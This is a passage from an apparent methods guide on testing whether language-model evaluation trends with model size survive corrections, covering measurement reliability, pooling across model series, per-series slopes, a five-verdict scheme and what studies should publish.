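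A trend that loses significance after a correction may still exist. To conclude that it is absent, a researcher needs a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every slope that would matter. Suppose a change of 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size would affect which model a hospital chooses. An interval from −1 to 2 points rules out a change that large, but an interval from −10 to 14 does not. It also helps to calculate an interval for the difference between the original and corrected slopes, because one slope can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ.

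### How noise weakens a correlation

Random error in a score lowers its correlation with model size. If *R* is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that isn't random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √*R*

A true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.57 at a reliability of 0.9 and as 0.42 at a reliability of 0.5. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 22 independent models at the higher reliability and 42 at the lower.

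A correction can cause this drop by itself. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 9 and the score's random error has a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.9. The researcher subtracts a null baseline that is the same at every size, but measures it with an error variance of 8. The reliability falls to 9/18, or 0.5, and the expected correlation falls from 0.57 to 0.42, although there was nothing to correct. The slope doesn't change on average, so it's better to compare slopes than correlations before and after a correction. It's also better to measure the baseline at least as precisely as the score.

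*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test that responds only weakly to an ability will have a shallower slope with model size. So the slopes of two metrics are comparable only if both metrics respond equally strongly to the property they measure.

### Pooling models from different series

Pooling several model series gives more data points but can create a slope or hide one. In the invented example below, series A has the three smaller models and series B the three larger ones.

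| Parameters (billions) | 1 (A) | 3 (A) | 9 (A) | 27 (B) | 81 (B) | 243 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend within either series | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rising trend within both series | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

In the first row, the pooled scores have a correlation of 0.88 with log size, although size makes no difference within either series. In the second row, scores rise by 0.10 at every step within a series, but the pooled slope is very close to zero.

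Both errors can occur in a single dataset. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measured how statistics of a model's activations correlated with an outcome across several African languages. Controlling for language reduced one correlation from 0.30 to 0.06 and changed another from −0.01 to −0.13. Someone who used the pooled results to choose between the two statistics would have picked the wrong one.

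Hardy and colleagues studied pooling with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. They estimated the average slope of benchmark scores with model size and let the slope vary by benchmark, architecture, submitter and tuning. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of the average slope, which they express as a reliability of 0.53 for the average. If the slopes are normally distributed, scores would fall with size in about one setting in seven, even though they rise on average.

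When they instead estimated a single general ability behind all six benchmarks, its slope with size had a reliability of 0.97. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.97 leaves out differences between benchmarks, the largest source of variation in the earlier figure. Still, the figures suggest that a trend on one benchmark may mostly reflect general ability. After accounting for general ability, most benchmarks had almost no remaining slope.

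Treating thousands of leaderboard models as independent also makes the estimates look too precise, because many of them are modified copies of a few base models. For a question about model size, a hundred fine-tuned versions of five base models are closer to five data points than to a hundred.

One solution is to fit a line for each series within a shared model:

score = (average intercept + series intercept) + (average slope + series slope) × log(size) + error

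*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of what models know in different languages, uses a version of this for right and wrong answers. The separate intercepts keep differences between series from being mistaken for an effect of size, and the separate slopes show whether the trend is similar across series. Two or three series are too few to estimate how much slopes vary in general, so it is better to report each slope separately.

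*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) suggests testing whether the slopes are equal before pooling groups. In one of its simulations, test scores explained 72% of the variation in outcomes in one group and 2% in another. In the pooled data they explained 27%, a figure that describes neither group. As with trends, failing to find a difference between slopes doesn't show that they are equal.

Studying each series separately leaves few data points, because few series have many sizes. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found that the match between model and brain activity rose with size across six Qwen2.5 models, with a correlation of 0.89. But four of the six have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the result depends heavily on the other two.

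### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Holds | The slope keeps its sign and rough size after every check that applies, in at least two series with five or more sizes each. If a known-answer test exists, the metric passes it at both ends of the size range. |
| Holds in part | The slope keeps its sign but is clearly smaller after correction, or the trend appears only in some series, tasks or ranges of size. |
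| Shape only | Scores keep rising or falling on every reasonable scale, but a jump, bend or plateau appears on only some of them. |
| Sign depends on the method | Two defensible versions of the measurement give opposite slopes on the same models, and each slope is larger than its own error. |
| Cannot be resolved by this design | The confidence interval includes both no trend and one large enough to matter, or the models differ in too much besides size, or most scores are at the floor or ceiling. |

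Requiring two series with five sizes is a judgement, not a statistical rule. If the metric were unrelated to model size, five sizes would still line up in perfect order, rising or falling, 1 time in 60. A second series guards against mistaking a peculiarity of one developer's training for a general trend.

The fourth verdict needs particular care because two noisy slopes often have opposite signs by chance. In the reanalysis of evaluation awareness, the differences between prompts mostly persisted on new test items, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

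None of the verdicts establishes that a trend is false. To attribute a trend entirely to the measurement, a researcher needs an interval for the corrected slope that excludes every value large enough to matter, and evidence that the correction would have preserved a real trend. One way to get this evidence is to add an artificial trend of known size to the data and check whether it survives the correction. This test would have helped in the debate over convergence, where calibrating the best-matching layers flattened trends that remained at fixed layers.

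### What a study should publish

Other researchers can run these checks only if the study gives them the material. The most useful items are:

1. The result for every question, model and condition, including answer probabilities, chains of thought and the judge's decisions.
2. Each model's exact release, training stage, width, number of layers and compression, and its parameter count with the counting method. The study should also list the models it left out and explain why.
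3. The null baseline and the best possible score at every size, together with accuracy and the number of cases that passed each filter.
4. The full text of all prompts and judge instructions, and code that records every setting.
5. A slope and confidence interval for each series, before and after each correction. Hardy and colleagues also recommend reporting how much the slopes vary and how much of the ranking size explains.
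6. A diagram of how the researchers think size, accuracy, the property and the score affect one another, and the smallest slope that would matter. They should write down both before they see the results, since either is easy to adjust afterwards to suit the trend.
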